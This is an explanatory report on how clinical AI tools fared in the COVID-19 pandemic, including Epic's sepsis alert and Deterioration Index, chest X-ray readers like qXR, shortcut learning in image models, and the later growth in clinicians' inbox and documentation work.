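Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of inpatients fell by 35 percent. Dividing one change by the other gives the rise in alerts per patient:

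1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2

An inpatient was therefore more than twice as likely to trigger an alert on a given day. The total number of alerts kept growing and two weeks later was 58 percent above its starting level. The average hospital in the study went from about 40 alerts a day to 63.

The number of inpatients fell because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Patients admitted for these operations tend to be less ill and rarely trigger the alert, so their absence raises the share of patients who do, but it cannot increase the number of alerts. The additional 410 alerts a day in the third week must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the remaining patients.

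Wong and colleagues counted alerts by the same rule at every hospital, so their figures do not exactly match the alerts staff saw. Michigan's staff, for instance, stopped seeing the alerts partway through the period. The study also has no data on staffing. These hospitals had fewer inpatients than usual, but the patients were sicker, and more than a quarter of those admitted with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. A nurse might have had fewer patients than in January but less time for each alert.

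### Fever with a different cause

COVID-19 often causes fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. In a logistic regression, each sign multiplies the patient's odds of sepsis by a fixed amount, and Epic had set these amounts before the virus existed. Suppose fever multiplies the odds by 2.5 and rapid breathing by 3. A patient with both signs who would otherwise score 1 then scores 7 and triggers the alert, whether the cause is a bacterial infection or the new virus.

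In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) blame this dataset shift for the shutdown at Michigan. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and they call the resulting alerts spurious. Wong and colleagues say more cautiously that dataset shift could have caused the increase, but that they did not measure the model's accuracy. Singh was an author of both publications, so the difference probably reflects what each group could prove. The claim that the alerts became less accurate rests on clinicians' judgement at the time.

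Some of the additional alerts may have been correct but useless. Severe COVID-19 can damage organs, so a patient who has it may well meet a definition of sepsis. But the bedside nurse already knows the patient is gravely ill, so the alert adds nothing. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The steps that follow an alert may therefore not suit a patient with COVID-19; antibiotics, for example, do not work against viruses.

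Michigan paused the alert three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Singh told Piatek that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The hospital already had a committee responsible for clinical AI, which acted on their complaints long before anyone had published a count of the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that every hospital have such a committee and make it easy for staff to report problems.

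These accounts don't show whether staff missed more cases of sepsis after the pause. But when a hospital announces a shutdown, clinicians at least know that they can't rely on the alert. In the Australian prescribing experiment, students missed fewer dangerous drugs when they knew the alerts were off than when the alerts were on but failed to warn them. They did best with correct alerts, so switching off a tool helps only if it has become bad enough.

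### How many alerts for one true case

The Epic model had performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, which leaves the number it caught:

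2,552 − 1,709 = 843

6,971 ÷ 843 = 8.3

Clinicians had to check about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis, and two thirds of the patients with sepsis never triggered an alert in time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, clinicians would have to check 15 patients per case if the alert appeared only when a patient's score first passed the threshold. If they checked every time the score passed it, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks per case.

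Many of the patients whom the model correctly identified were already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert was most likely to help these patients. Clinicians would have to check 38 patients to find one of them (6,971 divided by 183).

Nobody has published the same calculation for the spring of 2020. If the number of true cases stayed the same while alerts rose by 43 percent, clinicians would have had to check about 12 patients per case instead of eight. If the additional alerts were as accurate as the earlier ones, clinicians would still have had to check eight patients per case, but more patients each day.

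The researchers also measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference to Epic having built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

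Kamran and colleagues tested this explanation with 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. When they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model's area under the curve was 0.62. When they then removed the scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act, for example by ordering antibiotics or a blood culture, the area fell to 0.47, no better than chance. The model used treatments such as antibiotics as inputs, so part of its apparent accuracy came from signs that a doctor was already worried.

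A surge could make this worse. If overloaded doctors take longer to order tests and antibiotics, the model loses some of its most useful inputs when doctors most need a warning. But giving antibiotics to many COVID-19 patients as a precaution could raise the scores of people without sepsis. Kamran and colleagues included most of 2020 but did not report the pandemic months separately, so neither possibility has been confirmed.

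### Why a flood of alerts leads to dismissal

Staff could have responded to the additional alerts by checking more patients. If each check took five minutes, checking every alert at the average hospital would have taken just over three hours of staff time a day before the pandemic and more than five hours at the end of the study. Finding one patient with sepsis would have taken about 40 minutes, and finding one whose treatment was late would have taken more than three hours. A nurse with several deteriorating patients has good reason to spend that time caring for them instead.

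Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians dismiss alerts. One is that clinicians get too much information to tell what matters. The other is that they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen repeatedly. The researchers used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of primary care centres in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care between 2010 and mid-2013.

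For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20 percent of them, a colleague who gets four would be expected to accept 14 percent, and one who gets five, 10 percent. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later copies 88 percent of the time.

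Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians simply got used to alerts. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients seen late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and the researchers cite another study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

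They also found no link between acceptance and the amount of work, but this is weak evidence that a surge would not matter, because they measured work by how many patients and visits a clinician had in a year. A doctor with 2,000 visits may work more days than one with 1,000, without being more rushed on any of them. The records contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions, and the clinicians did not work on hospital wards. The finding on repetition is probably more relevant to the spring of 2020, because a COVID-19 patient with a fever could stay above the sepsis threshold for days and trigger the same alert repeatedly.

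In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital clinicians named time pressure as one of the causes of alert fatigue. They also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. The sepsis alert in the county emergency departments also appeared as clinicians opened a chart.

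Dismissing alerts is the opposite of the kind of automation bias in which people follow wrong output. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves correct. At Michigan, where 12 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis, that would mean responding to about one alert in eight. If staff chose which ones at random, they would find about 100 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. They would presumably choose better than that, but choosing well requires looking at the patient, which takes the time they are trying to save.

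Staff who dismiss alerts because they are tired of false alarms may still feel reassured when a patient has never triggered an alert. With a model that misses two thirds of cases, that reassurance is mostly unfounded. Staff can then miss sepsis both in patients whose alerts they dismiss and in patients the model fails to flag.

The harm from dismissing an alert depends on how much the alert would have helped. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Staff probably respond faster on shifts that are going well, which may explain part of the difference. In *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which combines 18 studies, the risk of death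 was 19 percent lower with sepsis alerts than without them. These results make it plausible that ignoring a good alert leads to more deaths. The Epic model was much less accurate, so ignoring it may have done less harm.

It is not certain that Michigan's nurses ignored the alert. Piatek notes that the study of alert volume did not measure alert fatigue. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, but this account covers the model's general history, not the first wave in particular.

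### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the Michigan validation. It told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers should before using it. It also said their threshold was too low for ward staff and would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. The company rejected the charge of secrecy, saying customers can see the full formula. In correspondence quoted by Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic added that the researchers had used a different definition of sepsis. It also pointed to a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the model was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

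Epic's argument about the threshold is weak because Michigan's choice was within Epic's range, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. Epic's points about tuning and definitions are stronger, and the company acted on both when it rebuilt the model. It began that work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released the second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new version combines many decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses the international consensus definition of sepsis.

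*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model at four American health systems, using 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

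Michigan had the lowest figures for the new version. Staff there would have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, as in 2019, but they would find 60 percent of cases instead of 33 percent. The two studies define sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. For sepsis in the next 12 hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know, staff at the four health systems would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts per case. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

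In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

Wong and colleagues used data from August 2023 to March 2025, so the new version has not been tested in conditions like those of spring 2020. Training the model on a hospital's own patients adapts it to past cases, which would not include a new disease. Noticing such a change in time would require monitoring.

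New arrivals could be a particular problem for the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 13.6 percent of the new version's scores in a patient's first two hours were high enough for an alert, compared with less than 3 percent later. A hospital that suddenly admits many patients would therefore get most of its alerts where staff are busiest. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count yet. That share would grow if the laboratory fell behind during a surge.

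## Chest-image readers and risk scores adopted for COVID-19

While Michigan was switching off its sepsis alert, other hospitals began using software that was new to them, either to read chest images or to score how likely patients were to get worse.

Doctors wanted help with images mainly because laboratory tests for the virus were slow. The standard test, PCR, looks for the virus's genetic material in a swab. Some results were taking more than 24 hours, and many NHS doctors were isolating at home, according to Health Innovation Manchester's *Royal Bolton Hospital joins forces with Qure.ai to use AI*. Until a result came back, the hospital had to decide where to put the patient without knowing whether they were infected. A chest X-ray takes minutes, and COVID-19 pneumonia often appears on it as hazy patches. CT scans, which combine many X-ray slices, show more detail. In Wuhan, doctors used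 software that assessed a CT scan in seconds, according to the BBC's *The groundbreaking way to search lungs for signs of Covid-19*. British hospitals mostly relied on ordinary X-rays.

Thomas Daniels, a respiratory specialist in Southampton, told the BBC that radiologists often took hours, and sometimes days, to report on an X-ray. The American College of Radiology advised against relying on chest scans to diagnose COVID-19.

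### Every chest X-ray in Bolton

Royal Bolton Hospital, near Manchester, was the first in the UK to use qXR, a chest X-ray reader from the Mumbai company Qure.ai. The hospital took more than 45,000 chest X-rays a year and had 20 radiologists, who each had about six of these X-rays to read per day in addition to other scans. AIS Channel's *Doctors are using AI to triage covid-19 patients* (2020) reports that patients often waited six hours or more for a specialist to look at their X-rays. Rizwan Malik, the lead radiologist, had designed a cautious trial of qXR in September 2019 to see whether it could shorten the wait.

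In HTN's *Royal Bolton NHS FT deployment of AI to support chest imaging*, Malik traces the hospital's decision to use AI on chest X-rays to a television report he watched in February 2020 about Italian doctors choosing who should get a ventilator bed. The hospital already had a board that vetted AI products by asking, for example, whether a product's data suited Bolton's patients and whether its approval covered the intended use. Qure.ai installed a server inside the hospital's network to keep the images there. The regulator first told the hospital to stop, but relented when the team challenged the decision. Soon the software was running automatically on every chest X-ray.

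The software checked chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, gave a score and estimated how much of the lung the disease had affected. Doctors could use these results to prioritise patients, or compare X-rays from different days to see whether a patient was improving. They remained responsible for the diagnosis and could override the software. Radiologists still wrote the formal report.

The radiologist's report was a weak safeguard, however, because it could arrive hours after the doctor had acted. Malik expected the software to help doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. Until the report came, only the doctor using the software was checking it. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, warned the BBC that an inexperienced doctor might change a patient's treatment because of a misread image.

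Malik, who had previously consulted for Qure.ai, told HTN that sceptical colleagues came to accept the software and then wanted more of it. HTN's article followed an award for the project and mentions faster triage, but gives no figures for patient outcomes or how often doctors followed the software. The growing enthusiasm could mean that the readings were good, or that doctors had stopped questioning them.

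### Radiologists reading at double speed

A hospital without such software can ask its radiologists to read faster. *The tradeoff dilemma* (Keen, 2015) describes an experiment in which Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues at Monmouth Medical Center in New Jersey tested how this affects accuracy. Five experienced radiologists, who normally took about ten minutes per scan, read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their usual workstations. Each read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty in half the time, and another radiologist checked the reports.

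The five radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10 percent) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27 percent) at double speed (p = 0.032). Five of the misses at double speed were in the simplest scans, so hurrying can make even experienced readers overlook obvious problems.

These rates allow a rough calculation for a radiologist who has an hour available and 12 scans waiting, assuming no scan contains more than one major miss.

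| | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read without a major miss | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| Scans read with a major miss | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Scans left unread | 6 | 0 |

Hurrying gives more patients a sound report within the hour, but it also produces about five times as many bad reports. Whether hurrying is better depends on how dangerous it is to leave a scan unread. Somebody will eventually read a scan that is still in the queue, but perhaps nobody will look at a misread one again until the patient gets worse.

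The experiment had only 60 scans at each speed, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percentage points. In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin criticise studies of reading speed for generalising from a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes some contrary evidence. Radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes each on 27 CT scans with reporting errors and 25.0 minutes each on scans in a control group. But radiologists who set their own pace presumably spend longer on difficult scans, where mistakes are also more likely, and this could hide any harm from hurrying. Studying whole shifts comes closer to the conditions of a surge, and Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues found more diagnostic errors on neuroradiology shifts with many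 scans to read, according to Yee (2022), in *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*.

The radiologists in Sokolovskaya's study worked without AI. The study's results show why a hospital might want an automated reader, but not whether hurried radiologists would notice its mistakes.

### Hundreds of models, almost none ready for use

In 2020, researchers published hundreds of models for reading COVID-19 chest images, many with impressive results. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed those that appeared before 3 October. The team read 319 papers in full and excluded most of them because they omitted details needed to repeat the work, such as how the images were prepared. That left 61 studies, or 62 in the version published in 2021. The team concluded that none of these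 models was fit for clinical use.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed COVID-19 prediction models of every kind in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and updated the review as more appeared. By April 2020 they had found 66 models, including 34 that diagnosed COVID-19 from images, and they rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. The final version, completed in 2022, focuses on models that predict how patients will fare. They assessed 606 of these models or tests of them, and rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was having too few patients.

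A high risk of bias means that the reported accuracy is probably too high, but the model may still work. Wynants and colleagues named a few models that performed adequately in sound studies, including the ISARIC4C Deterioration model. Even in studies at low risk of bias, though, accuracy was lower when researchers tested models on new patients. The C index, equivalent here to the area under the curve, ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 in studies that developed a model and from 0.56 to 0.78 in tests elsewhere.

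### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

To build an image reader, developers collect X-rays from people with and without the disease and adjust the model until it can separate the two groups. Early in the pandemic, few developers had enough COVID-19 images from one place, so many took their positive images from one source and their negative ones from another. Training doesn't force a model to use the lungs, so it can learn to separate the groups by any consistent difference between the sources.

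Sometimes this difference was the patients' age. In 16 of the 61 studies that Roberts and colleagues examined, the comparison group came from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by recognising children. Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues removed the lungs from the images. Their model could still identify which collection an image came from with near-perfect accuracy, and it identified COVID-19 images better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.68.

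DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the usual way to find out what the models learned. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with more than 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models performed well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain. The researchers mapped which parts of an image had influenced the result. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the picture and the markers that show left and right, whose style differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one.

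A patient's position during an X-ray can also distort a model's results. Patients who can stand usually have their X-ray taken from behind, while those too ill to get up have it taken from the front. The view therefore indicates how ill someone is, and a model can rely on it instead of signs of disease. The doctor learns nothing new from such a model, because the doctor can already see that the patient is in bed. The model might also flag almost everyone on a ward full of bedridden patients.

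Developers can catch some of these shortcuts by testing a model on images from another hospital, but 47 of the 61 studies tested their models only on images from the training source. Of the 13 that reported an outside test, one used a collection that, unknown to the researchers, contained its training images. Roberts and colleagues blame such mistakes on "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from older collections and release under a new name. An outside test can also miss a shortcut that is present in both collections. DeGrave and colleagues found that positioning differed between infected and uninfected patients in both of theirs, so a model could use the same shortcut on the Spanish images as on the American ones.

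Other flaws made models look better than they were. In a few studies, the diagnosis the model had to predict came from the same images the model was given. Images from medical publications probably overrepresent severe or unusual cases, so a model trained on them may do worst with early disease, where doctors most need help.

These findings do not prove that the products hospitals used were equally poor. DeGrave and colleagues tested their own imitations of published models, while Bolton's software was a tuberculosis reader that Qure.ai had adapted. Better data can also help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Still, a doctor who sees only a score can't tell whether it reflects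 the patient's lungs or a marker in the corner of the X-ray.

### The Deterioration Index

Epic, which made the sepsis model, also supplied the Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that indicates how likely a patient is to need intensive care, based on vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals tap Epic AI tool to identify COVID-19 patients*, Epic had built it with data from before the pandemic, and hospitals shortened their usual testing to use it for the new disease. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) summarises a STAT report from April 2020 that dozens of hospitals were already using it for COVID-19. Doctors said they couldn't wait for validation, which might take months or years. Epic later said that 21 organisations were using the score for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients.

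*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports an independent test of the index on 392 COVID-19 admissions to one academic hospital between March and May 2020. In 103 of them, the patient died or needed a ventilator or intensive care. The index's area under the curve was 0.79, well above the sepsis model's at Michigan.

The researchers also examined a threshold of 68.8, which about 55 patients reached. About 41 of them deteriorated, usually about a day after first passing it. Staff would have had to check four patients to find three who were going to get worse, compared with eight checks per case for the sepsis alert, so a high score was worth acting on. But the other 62 patients who deteriorated did not reach the threshold beforehand, so a score below it offered little reassurance. The greater danger for hurried staff was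 probably an omission error, in which they would overlook a deteriorating patient because the score had not flagged them.

Later results were less favourable. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million scores from 13,737 patients in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. The index performed acceptably when they judged each score separately but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. The two results can differ because the software recalculates the score every few minutes, so a patient who is gravely ill for days contributes hundreds of high scores that all count as correct. The index also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The 2021 evaluation had found no difference by race or sex, but its 392 admissions were too few to show much about small groups.

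Less is known about what clinicians did with the index. Doctors told reporters that it helped them decide whom to watch more closely. The Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes a survey in which 12 of 26 responding hospitals had used machine learning or automated decision systems in their pandemic response. These figures count hospitals that had a tool, not cases in which a doctor moved a patient, or left one alone, because of a score.

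### A score for patients who might go home

NYU Langone Health, a group of hospitals in New York, did ask its clinicians. Its staff had developed a model that predicted good outcomes instead of bad ones. In Healthcare IT News' *Researchers combine AI with EHRs to improve hospitalization predictions*, Yindalon Aphinyanaphongs of NYU explains that predicting who might need an intensive care bed would not have changed treatment, because those beds were already going to patients in immediate need. The model identified patients who were unlikely to have a serious problem in the next 96 hours and might be able to go home, freeing a bed. From early May 2020, clinicians could add the score to their patient lists, where it appeared in green, orange or red.

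Yang, Aphinyanaphongs and colleagues surveyed staff that July for *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Provider Use of a Novel Machine Learning*. Of the 159 who answered the question about the tool, only 38 had used it. Users reported less uncertainty about caring for COVID-19 patients than non-users did, and the senior doctors among them felt better able to plan discharges. But staff had chosen whether to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Only 28 percent of those invited had replied.

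The researchers then interviewed ten hospital doctors, five of whom had used the score. Users said they formed their own opinion of a patient first and then compared it with the score. If they thought a patient could leave but the score was red, they investigated further, perhaps by talking to the patient or asking them to walk. If the score was green but they thought the patient was too ill to leave, they usually trusted their own judgement. Yang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have used the score mainly to decide whom to keep in hospital, although it was meant to identify patients who could be discharged.

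Doctors also used the score less as they got to know the disease. One complained that a model becomes "meaningless after a while" if it disagrees with the doctor too often or always agrees. Another already felt confident enough by April, before the tool was available, to discharge patients more readily. A model for a new disease needs data from past patients, and by the time developers have collected enough, the doctors who treated those patients have learned from them too. Staff who arrive later from other departments may find the model more useful.

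Yang and colleagues see the interviews as evidence against the fear that clinicians will blindly accept a model's recommendations. That interpretation is reasonable, but the interviews support it only weakly. They took place five months or more after the tool was introduced, and few doctors would say they had followed a score without thinking. Clinicians who form an opinion first can also still be influenced by a tool. The pathologists in the countdown experiment also judged each image first, yet on average they moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's.

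NYU Langone's *COVID-19 Predictive Model* provides firmer evidence from a randomised trial at the same institution. It reports that showing clinicians the score was safe but did not shorten patients' stays. Doctors may have disregarded green scores, or they may already have agreed with the score. Patients may also have been waiting for something other than a doctor's decision, such as a place in a nursing home.

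The reviews therefore don't prove that bad models misled doctors in 2020. Roberts's and Wynants's teams examined the models themselves. A wrong output harms a patient only if a hospital uses the model, a clinician acts on the output or is reassured by it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. At NYU, clinicians often did not use the score or did not follow it. None of these studies traced a patient's injury to a clinician's decision based on a wrong reading.

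### When nobody else can read the X-ray

The case for using an imperfect reader depends on what would happen without it. In a hospital like Bolton, a radiologist might not see the X-ray for six hours, and until then a less experienced doctor would have to interpret it alone. The software can be worth using if it helps that doctor interpret the X-ray better, even if a radiologist would do better still.

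In *Re-purposing qXR for COVID-19*, Qure.ai reports testing its software on 11,479 X-rays, 515 of them from patients with a positive PCR test. The software flagged 91.2 percent of the infected patients and did not flag 77.5 percent of the others. Suppose 100 patients with breathing problems arrive overnight, 40 of them have COVID-19, and the test results will come the next day. At those rates, the software would flag about 50 patients, 36 of whom would be infected, and would miss three or four infected patients. If the hospital put the two groups on separate wards, about one in 14 patients on the ward for unflagged patients would have the virus, compared with two in five on a mixed ward.

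That is a considerable benefit, and the test results would reveal most of the mistakes within a day. But the company produced these figures itself, and reports about the software's training conflict. The BBC reports 2.5 million training images and HTN 25 million. The BBC also reports that the training images included about 500 confirmed COVID-19 cases, and HTN that developers used another 11,000 images to prepare the software, but both numbers closely match Qure.ai's test set. Perhaps the journalists confused testing with training. If Qure.ai used the same images for both, its accuracy figures are too high.

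The software might also raise more false alarms in an emergency department, where many uninfected patients have heart failure or another kind of pneumonia, which can cloud the lungs as COVID-19 does. If it cleared only half of the uninfected patients, the hospital would put 30 of them on the COVID-19 ward instead of 13 or 14, and some could catch the virus there.

Using the same software to decide who goes home is harder to justify, because a patient it misses may have left before the test result or the radiologist's report arrives. Software that relies on shortcuts could be worse than none if it leads a doctor to dismiss a correct suspicion, and Wynants and colleagues warn that unreliable predictions may do more harm than good. But software can also detect something nobody was looking for. At the University of California San Diego, it flagged pneumonia in a patient who was having an X-ray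 for another reason and who then tested positive for COVID-19.

Oakden-Rayner told the BBC that hospitals should be free to try new tools in an emergency but should wait for proper vetting before relying on them. He wanted randomised trials and thought the evidence would not be hard to get. NYU's trial suggests he was right that a hospital could test a tool during the pandemic, though it tested a risk score, not an image reader.

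### Chest-image readers in 2025 and 2026

Demand for image readers that only diagnose COVID-19 fell once laboratory tests became easy to get. Wynants and colleagues dropped diagnostic models from their review because testing had become widely available after the summer of 2020. Bolton's software, qXR, had broader uses. In *The impact of AI at the Royal Bolton NHS Hospital, UK*, Qure.ai lists COVID-19 as one of 29 findings the software can detect.

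Researchers still report high accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, an October 2025 review, cites experiments on COVID-19 images with areas under the curve of up to 0.95. Roberts and colleagues distrusted similar figures in 2020, and accuracy in an experiment does not show how an automated reader affects decisions on a ward. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, also from 2025, still attributes much of the shortage of usable models to shortcuts and notes that adding more data does not necessarily help. Its developers have released free software that checks large image collections for such problems before anyone trains a model on them.

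A hospital that buys a chest-image reader in 2026 still has good reason to test it on its own patients first, including those too ill to stand for an X-ray. With a new disease, the hospital would have few patients to test it on in the first weeks, and the surge might begin before it had enough for a proper test.

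## More messages and notes, and AI drafts that must be checked

Clinicians spend much of their day writing notes, reading colleagues' notes and answering patients' messages, and the pandemic added to this work. Software can now draft some of the text, but a clinician still has to check each draft before it goes to a patient or into the record. A draft therefore saves time only if checking it is faster than writing the text from scratch, or if the clinician skips the check.

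### Patients' messages before and after March 2020

Most American health systems have a website or app through which patients can write to their doctors. Holmgren, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on clinician ambulatory electronic health*, used data from Epic's record system to follow outpatient clinicians at 366 health systems from December 2019 to December 2020. Messages from patients rose 57 percent from their earlier level. Each additional message was associated with 2.3 more minutes a day spent in the record system.

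The average time clinicians spent in electronic health records fell from just over 80 minutes a day before mid-March 2020 to 65 minutes in the week of 29 March, then rose to 86 minutes from July onwards, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the pandemic changed clinician EHR use*. For these clinicians, the extra screen work came after the first wave had peaked. The figures do not cover doctors on hospital wards, whose experience that spring may have been very different.

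*Trends in Electronic Health Record Inbox Messaging During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Nath, Williams and colleagues, 2021) studied 419 physicians in a New England network. Requests for medical advice more than doubled among those in primary care, although they saw 16 percent fewer patients each month. Their total messages rose only from 45 to 46 a day during the pandemic because they received fewer automatic notices and fewer messages from colleagues. But answering a patient who describes a new symptom takes more thought than reading a notice, which may need only a glance, and the physicians' time in the inbox rose by 3.4 minutes a day. At 2.3 minutes per message, the additional requests should have taken about five minutes. The 3.4 minutes don't include time spent looking things up elsewhere in the record before answering, which may explain the difference.

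Other specialties had similar increases. *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* (Kim, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) compared the year before the pandemic with the year from March 2021 at two academic centres. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (Holmgren, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 15,000 cancer specialists.

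| | Before the pandemic | After it began | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, per primary care physician per day | 1.8 | 3.9 | Nath and colleagues |
| Time in the inbox, per primary care physician per day | 21.7 min | 25.1 min | Nath and colleagues |
| Patient messages viewed, per physician per day, St Louis | 2.3 | 5.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| Patient messages viewed, per physician per day, San Francisco | 5.0 | 7.3 | Kim and colleagues |
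| Patient messages, per cancer specialist per week | 10.0 | 13.4 | Holmgren and colleagues |
| Time in the record, per cancer specialist per week | 400 min | 465 min | Holmgren and colleagues |

Kim and colleagues found that physicians also spent more time on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, 15 percent more in St Louis and 22 percent more in San Francisco. This may be partly because many visits had moved to video or telephone. In weeks when physicians saw nobody in person, they spent 2.7 more hours on documentation in St Louis and 1.4 more in San Francisco. A doctor who can't examine the patient may have to rely more on the record. Holmgren's team also suspected that telemedicine played a part. Jercich's *Clinicians have spent even more time in the EHR during COVID-19* reports their suggestion that it led more patients to sign up for the portal and then get used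 to writing to their doctors.

Patients kept sending more messages after the emergency ended, from an average of 0.99 portal messages per American patient in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). Office visits also rose by 17 percent, so the messages were evidently not replacing visits. A hospital facing a new surge will start with many more messages than it had in early 2020, and if it moves doctors from clinics to wards, someone else will have to handle their full inboxes.

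### Notes that are half copied

A doctor who takes over an unfamiliar patient depends on the notes, and surges bring many such handovers. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) measured repetition in all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Pennsylvania, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program checked every run of ten words in each note and marked it as duplicate if the same run had already appeared in the patient's record.

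By this measure, 50.1 percent of the text was duplicated, and the true share is probably higher because the program could not detect paraphrase. The share rose from 33 percent in 2015 to 54 percent in 2020. The pandemic can't explain most of that increase, which fits a longer trend. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that at another academic centre, the median share of repeated text in outpatient notes had already risen from 47.9 percent in 2009 to 58.8 percent in 2018. In the 2018 notes, clinicians typed only 29 percent of the text and copied 15 percent. The rest came from templates.

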